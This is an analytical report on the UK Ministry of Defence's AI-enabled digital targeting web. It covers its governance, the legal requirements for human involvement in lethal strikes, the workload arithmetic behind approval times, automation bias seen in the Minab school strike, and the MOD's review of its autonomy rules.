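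Officials had told companies only that they wanted to increase the "scale, pace and precision" of targeting by 2030. The paper proposed judging success by whether Britain could show working, integrated targeting at Steadfast Defender 2027, the next edition of NATO's largest exercise. This is a better test than a ministerial announcement because allied forces would see whether the links worked.

Officials accepted part of the criticism, telling RUSI that the governance was imperfect and that they were willing to change it. By January 2026 the MOD was setting up a Defence Targeting Enterprise Office, which Pollard said would help orchestrate work across the department. He did not say that it could overrule the armed services or control their budgets.

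A year after that first assessment, Sylvia's November 2026 study for RUSI was more positive. It found that the web had made significant progress, both as a concept and in technical integration, and had "set strong foundations", though there were gaps in implementation. Sylvia calls the web a "targeting superstructure", a layer above the individual systems that links sensors, decision-makers and effectors on land, at sea and in the air with headquarters and the MOD's central services. It also has to keep supplying those users with software and bringing in new tools. The MOD could then connect a new missile or drone to this layer instead of building a separate chain for each weapon.

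Progress is hard to judge partly because the web has two missions. One is to improve targeting, and the other, which Sylvia considers about as important, is to bring the MOD's scattered digital systems together around a single use. The MOD could make progress on the second for years before commanders noticed faster targeting.

Sylvia therefore assesses the web against practical benchmarks in the four areas he says the MOD must align: organisations, technology, trust and operational focus. His eight recommendations show where he thinks the gaps are.

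- **Organisations:** the web's leaders need more authority and resources, and the bodies involved need more people with digital skills. Industry needs clearer signals about funding, and regular contact with the web's teams that does not depend on who knows whom.
- **Technology:** the MOD should publish its reference architecture (the common plan showing how the parts connect) and its standards. It should also plan now for links with air and missile defence, command systems and allied networks.
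- **Trust:** security and safety checks have to be thorough without stopping regular software updates.
- **Operational focus:** exercises should test the web at a realistic scale and measure the results on the battlefield, as well as whether data arrives.

Several of these repeat complaints from October 2025. The leaders still lacked enough authority, companies still wanted clearer funding four months after the investment plan, and the MOD had still not published the common architecture. The Norway trial was a good start on testing, but it involved only one commando force, a much smaller scale than a major war, which might produce hundreds of targets a day.

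Sylvia returned to the question of authority on 26 November in RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, which argues that Ukraine's success with digital warfare owes less to AI than to integrating systems and data under strong authority. British ministers have promoted the web as underpinned by "world leading AI", and the investment plan has given it more money. If Sylvia is right, the MOD could improve the web's chances more by giving someone the power to make the Army, Navy and RAF use the same standards than by adding AI or money, and it would cost very little.

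## How much human judgement would remain in targeting?

British policy requires human involvement in attacks, but it does not require a person to approve each one. The MOD's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, accepted AI in weapons on condition that those that identify, select and attack targets have "context-appropriate human involvement", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*.

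That wording rules out weapons with no human oversight. It does not specify who must be involved, at what stage, or with how much time and information, nor whether one approval can cover a series of attacks. It is hard to think of an arrangement that would clearly break the rule, short of removing people altogether.

There is a practical reason for the flexibility. British forces already use Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and POST noted in an earlier briefing that such defences react faster than their operators. A sailor who had to approve each burst would approve it too late. The important human decision is when to switch the gun on, which may be enough at sea with a missile approaching, but would not be for a strike on a building in a town. Breeze (2023) says in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence* that complying with the law gets harder as weapons become more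 autonomous.

Britain does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons that act without human intervention, according to POST, but how much this means depends on how such weapons are defined. The MOD once defined "fully autonomous" weapons as machines able to understand higher-level intent, which few if any weapons could do, but Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that it has withdrawn that definition. Watts prefers a much broader one, which includes any weapon that selects a target and applies force without immediate human control, even if people chose the type of target beforehand. A drone sent to find and destroy any tank in a given area would probably meet Watts's definition but not the MOD's old one.

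### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, applies whatever software armed forces use. Under the rule of distinction, they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose methods that limit harm to civilians, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. Proportionality forbids attacking even a military target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

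Software can help a good deal with distinction, for instance by comparing a building's coordinates with a list of hospitals. Proportionality is much harder to automate, because there is no agreed way to weigh a destroyed headquarters against the lives of the people next door. British commanders work within a targeting directive, which states who may take which decisions, and rules of engagement, which state when they may use force. Tollast and colleagues explain that where an attack might kill civilians, staff have to estimate and reduce the risk, and then someone with the authority has to accept what remains.

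POST points out that no international law explicitly mentions the use of AI in war, but the targeting web could make existing legal duties more demanding. Whether a check is feasible depends on what the commander could realistically find out, and a commander with recent images from a dozen sensors will find it harder to argue that nobody could have known a school was there.

### What the MOD has told industry

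The Strategic Defence Review's overview uses the phrase "military systems making decisions at machine-speed" to describe modern warfare in general. The line is not an instruction to take people out of British targeting. The reviewers also warned that Britain's competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" in developing or using new technology. When an MP quoted this warning in the Commons in June 2025 and asked what specific measures would prevent harm, Pollard replied that Britain would keep to its legal obligations and its society's values. According to Hansard, he also mentioned talks on lethal autonomy at the United Nations and elsewhere, but named no new safeguard.

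The MOD's instructions to suppliers are more detailed but less consistent. In the Challenge Book of March 2026, the MOD required that humans "remain in the loop", which normally means that a person must approve each decision before the system acts. But the sentence continues "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which, read literally, means that the software takes the decisions and people assist it. The MOD almost certainly meant the opposite, because in the accompanying scenario AI makes recommendations and human operators validate them.

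One of the same book's guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". This means designers should plan for operations at machine speed, with explanations of what the software did, records that nobody can alter, and "policy-as-code", meaning rules that the software enforces automatically. With these safeguards, a system could refuse to pass on any target on the no-strike list, and investigators could later see who approved what. But a rule has to be precise before anyone can code it, so policy-as-code suits a list of protected buildings better than a judgement about proportionality.

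Slides for an industry day that same month went further, listing "automation by default, human by exception" as one of the strategic principles, according to Tollast and colleagues. If this covers approving attacks, it is hard to reconcile with a human in the loop. A human in the loop has to agree before anything happens, whereas under "human by exception" the process continues unless something causes a person to step in. The principle would be unobjectionable if it covered only moving data between headquarters, translating formats and sending drones to take a second look. The phrase does not specify which steps it covers, and Tollast and colleagues found that the people who do targeting often lacked a shared understanding of how their role would change.

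They also describe how the human decision could disappear without anyone announcing it. If software assigned drones as well as weapons to targets, a drone could investigate something a satellite had detected and send the coordinates to an artillery unit within seconds, with no person involved between detection and firing. Whether a person approved the shot would depend on how the MOD configured the system.

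### The case for speed

Tollast and colleagues illustrate the workload with a British brigade fighting a Russian combined arms army, a much larger formation that the head of the British Army wants a brigade to be able to defeat. One such army has 170 drone crews. A full-strength army could have 40 to 45 targets in its headquarters alone, as well as dozens of medium-range air defence systems whose radars might transmit only briefly. A single direction finder can pick up dozens of signals at once. No realistic number of staff could analyse all the resulting information unaided before the targets moved.

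The enemy's speed matters too. In June 2026 the defence secretary and the UK Ministry of Defence's most senior officials told all staff that Britain would lose its operational advantage if it did not adopt AI faster than its adversaries. Their letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), cites Ukraine's experience as a reason to go faster. Cassy had made a related argument for Chatham House about "tempo dominance", the idea that the side that learns and adapts fastest wins. This is a strong argument for weekly software updates but a weaker one for approving strikes in seconds.

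Supporters also expect better decisions, because more data about each target could help the military identify it more reliably, choose a better weapon and estimate civilian harm more accurately. Tollast and colleagues regard this vision as still "elusive". According to The Canary, David Omand, a former head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has come to believe that AI can weigh the factors a human drone operator considers, and he wants a moral component built into future weapons. Omand advises an investment firm with large interests in AI, though that does not make his argument wrong.

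Software can speed up targeting without rushing human judgement. If it saves an officer 20 minutes of copying details between systems, the officer could spend that time examining the target. The headquarters could instead use the time to process more targets.

### How long would an officer have?

Suppose a headquarters receives 600 proposed targets a week, and four officers can each spend 20 hours a week approving or rejecting them. These are illustrative assumptions, not MOD figures. The officers have 4,800 minutes between them, or eight minutes per target. The table shows what happens if the number of targets rises.

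| Proposed targets | Time per decision with four officers | Officers needed to keep eight minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 a week | 8 minutes | 4 |
| 300 a day | 2 minutes 17 seconds | 14 |
| 3,000 a day | 14 seconds | 140 |

The last row uses a figure from a European general, who told Tollast and colleagues of an ambition to identify 3,000 targets a day. That does not mean attacking them all, but somebody or something would still have to decide which ones to attack.

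Greater accuracy does not necessarily solve the problem. If 2% of the 600 weekly proposals are mistakes, the officers have 12 to catch. If better software halves the error rate but the flow rises to 300 proposals a day, they have 21 mistakes to catch a week and less than a third of the time to review each proposal. Strikes would be more accurate on average, but the number of wrong ones could still rise.

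These averages treat all targets alike, but real targets vary widely. An officer might need a minute to assess a tank in an empty field and a whole morning to assess a block of flats. A sensible headquarters would sort the cases and save its officers' time for the difficult ones, which is the best argument for "human by exception". But this depends on reliable sorting, and software that has mistaken a school for a barracks may well put the school among the easy cases.

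### The case against

Critics raised these worries before the review was published. When the government announced the web, Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence warned that it could make violence "more opaque, less accountable, and increasingly automated", as the Morning Star's *MoD's £1bn AI spend could make violence ‘more opaque, less accountable’* (2025) reported. In *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, Drone Wars UK accepted that algorithms process data much faster than people, but argued that faster targeting decisions significantly erode oversight and accountability. It also doubted that a system which finds tanks on an open plain during an exercise would do as well in a city.

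Approval could become a formality. An officer with 14 seconds can check that the recommendation looks normal, but can't examine the images behind it. People also tend to trust software that has usually been right, so officers may check less carefully as the software improves. After a mistake, the officer could blame the system's recommendation, and the supplier could blame the officer's approval. The MOD's position that people remain responsible settles whom to blame, but it is unfair to an officer who had no realistic chance of spotting the error.

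The Conversation's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* (2025) objected to the reviewers' remark about competitors' standards. The article accepted that rivals might well behave worse, but argued that Britain should not lower its own standards in response, because ethics is also about "who we are". By contrast, Tollast and colleagues found that several people working in targeting doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, arguing that Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them and that the delay could be dangerous. The delay may lead to deaths, but the duty to protect civilians still applies when the other side ignores it.

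RUSI objected most sharply to another principle on the industry-day slides, that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues wrote that this "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards", which by their nature add steps and time. Their project received funding from Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, which all sell technology to armed forces, so the criticism did not come from people hostile to the industry.

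The first half of the principle is mostly right. An automatic check against the no-strike list would be quicker than a manual one, and commanders may act more readily when they trust the checks, so good safeguards can save some time. The second half is a problem because legal review exists to stop the wrong attacks, and it can't do that if it is never allowed to constrain the tempo.

Human judgement also has military value. An enemy can broadcast false radio and radar signals to attract expensive missiles. Tollast and colleagues expect that people will have to make many of these targeting decisions in several stages. A mobile phone mast might be helping enemy drones to navigate while friendly troops and civilians depend on it. Without staff to coordinate priorities, a fast, decentralised force might also use its weapons on whatever it found first, wearing the enemy down without defeating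 it.

The people making targeting judgements are likely to be more junior than before. In counter-terrorism campaigns, senior commanders and even ministers grew used to close involvement in sensitive operations. That can't continue with hundreds of strikes a day and unreliable communications, so Tollast and colleagues expect most decisions to pass to mid-level or junior commanders. They add that ministers will have to accept the political consequences of strikes they did not control. Ministers may be reluctant because, as an MOD official told the researchers, the damage from a strike now appears on social media immediately.

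### The Minab school strike

The clearest recent warning comes from the 2026 war against Iran. By some accounts, the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds. During the campaign, an American attack on a school in Minab reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines targeting data and automates parts of the targeting work.

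Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that officials told Bloomberg some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Bloomberg's sources added that people who use tools like Maven often understand them differently from the terms of the contract. This matters because an officer who wrongly believes that the software has already checked for something has a reason not to check it again.

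Others have blamed human error. Both explanations can be true, because trusting software too much is a human error that the software's design can make more likely. A single strike can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more common. Tollast and colleagues also find it hard to separate the civilian deaths in Iran from a political decision in Washington to cut the Pentagon's civilian protection offices. Some scholars conclude that the outcome depends mainly on the armed force using the software and how seriously it takes the law, while others see risks in the technology itself. The Minab strike gives some support to both views. It should worry the MOD either way, because the department recently pointed to weaknesses in its own policies for limiting civilian harm.

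Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This could prevent some disasters, but it could also give tired staff another reason to assume that someone else has checked the intelligence.

There is little public data on how well human checks work in this kind of targeting. The web's planned records would let the MOD collect some. It could measure how long officers spend on each approval and how often they reject the software's advice, and it could plant false targets in exercises to see how many they catch. If officers approved nearly everything within seconds, including the false targets, human approval would be a formality.

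### The rules under review

The MOD began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026, amid concern that they were not "fit for the current era", according to Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*. In May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that exceptional circumstances might justify taking people out of some targeting decisions. He also told the Financial Times that Britain had strict rules on autonomous weapons and "we'll stick to them".

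These statements may be consistent under the 2022 policy, though they sound contradictory. If the appropriate level of human involvement depends on the context, ministers could decide that a mass drone attack on a warship calls for very little of it without changing the policy. Few people would object to that. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning would later cover attacks on land near civilians, since a commander facing hundreds of targets a day could also call the circumstances exceptional.

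In their letter of June 2026, senior leaders at the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) promised to develop the department's "legal and ethical framework for the use of AI". This was the last of 11 actions under the heading "People and Culture", and it had no deadline. The MOD also plans to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways of rapidly testing any model from any supplier. In the same letter, the leaders asked the whole department for a cultural shift "away from scepticism" about AI. That may be sound advice for someone drafting a spreadsheet or a training plan, but an officer approving strikes needs to stay sceptical, and the new framework would be a good place to make that clear.
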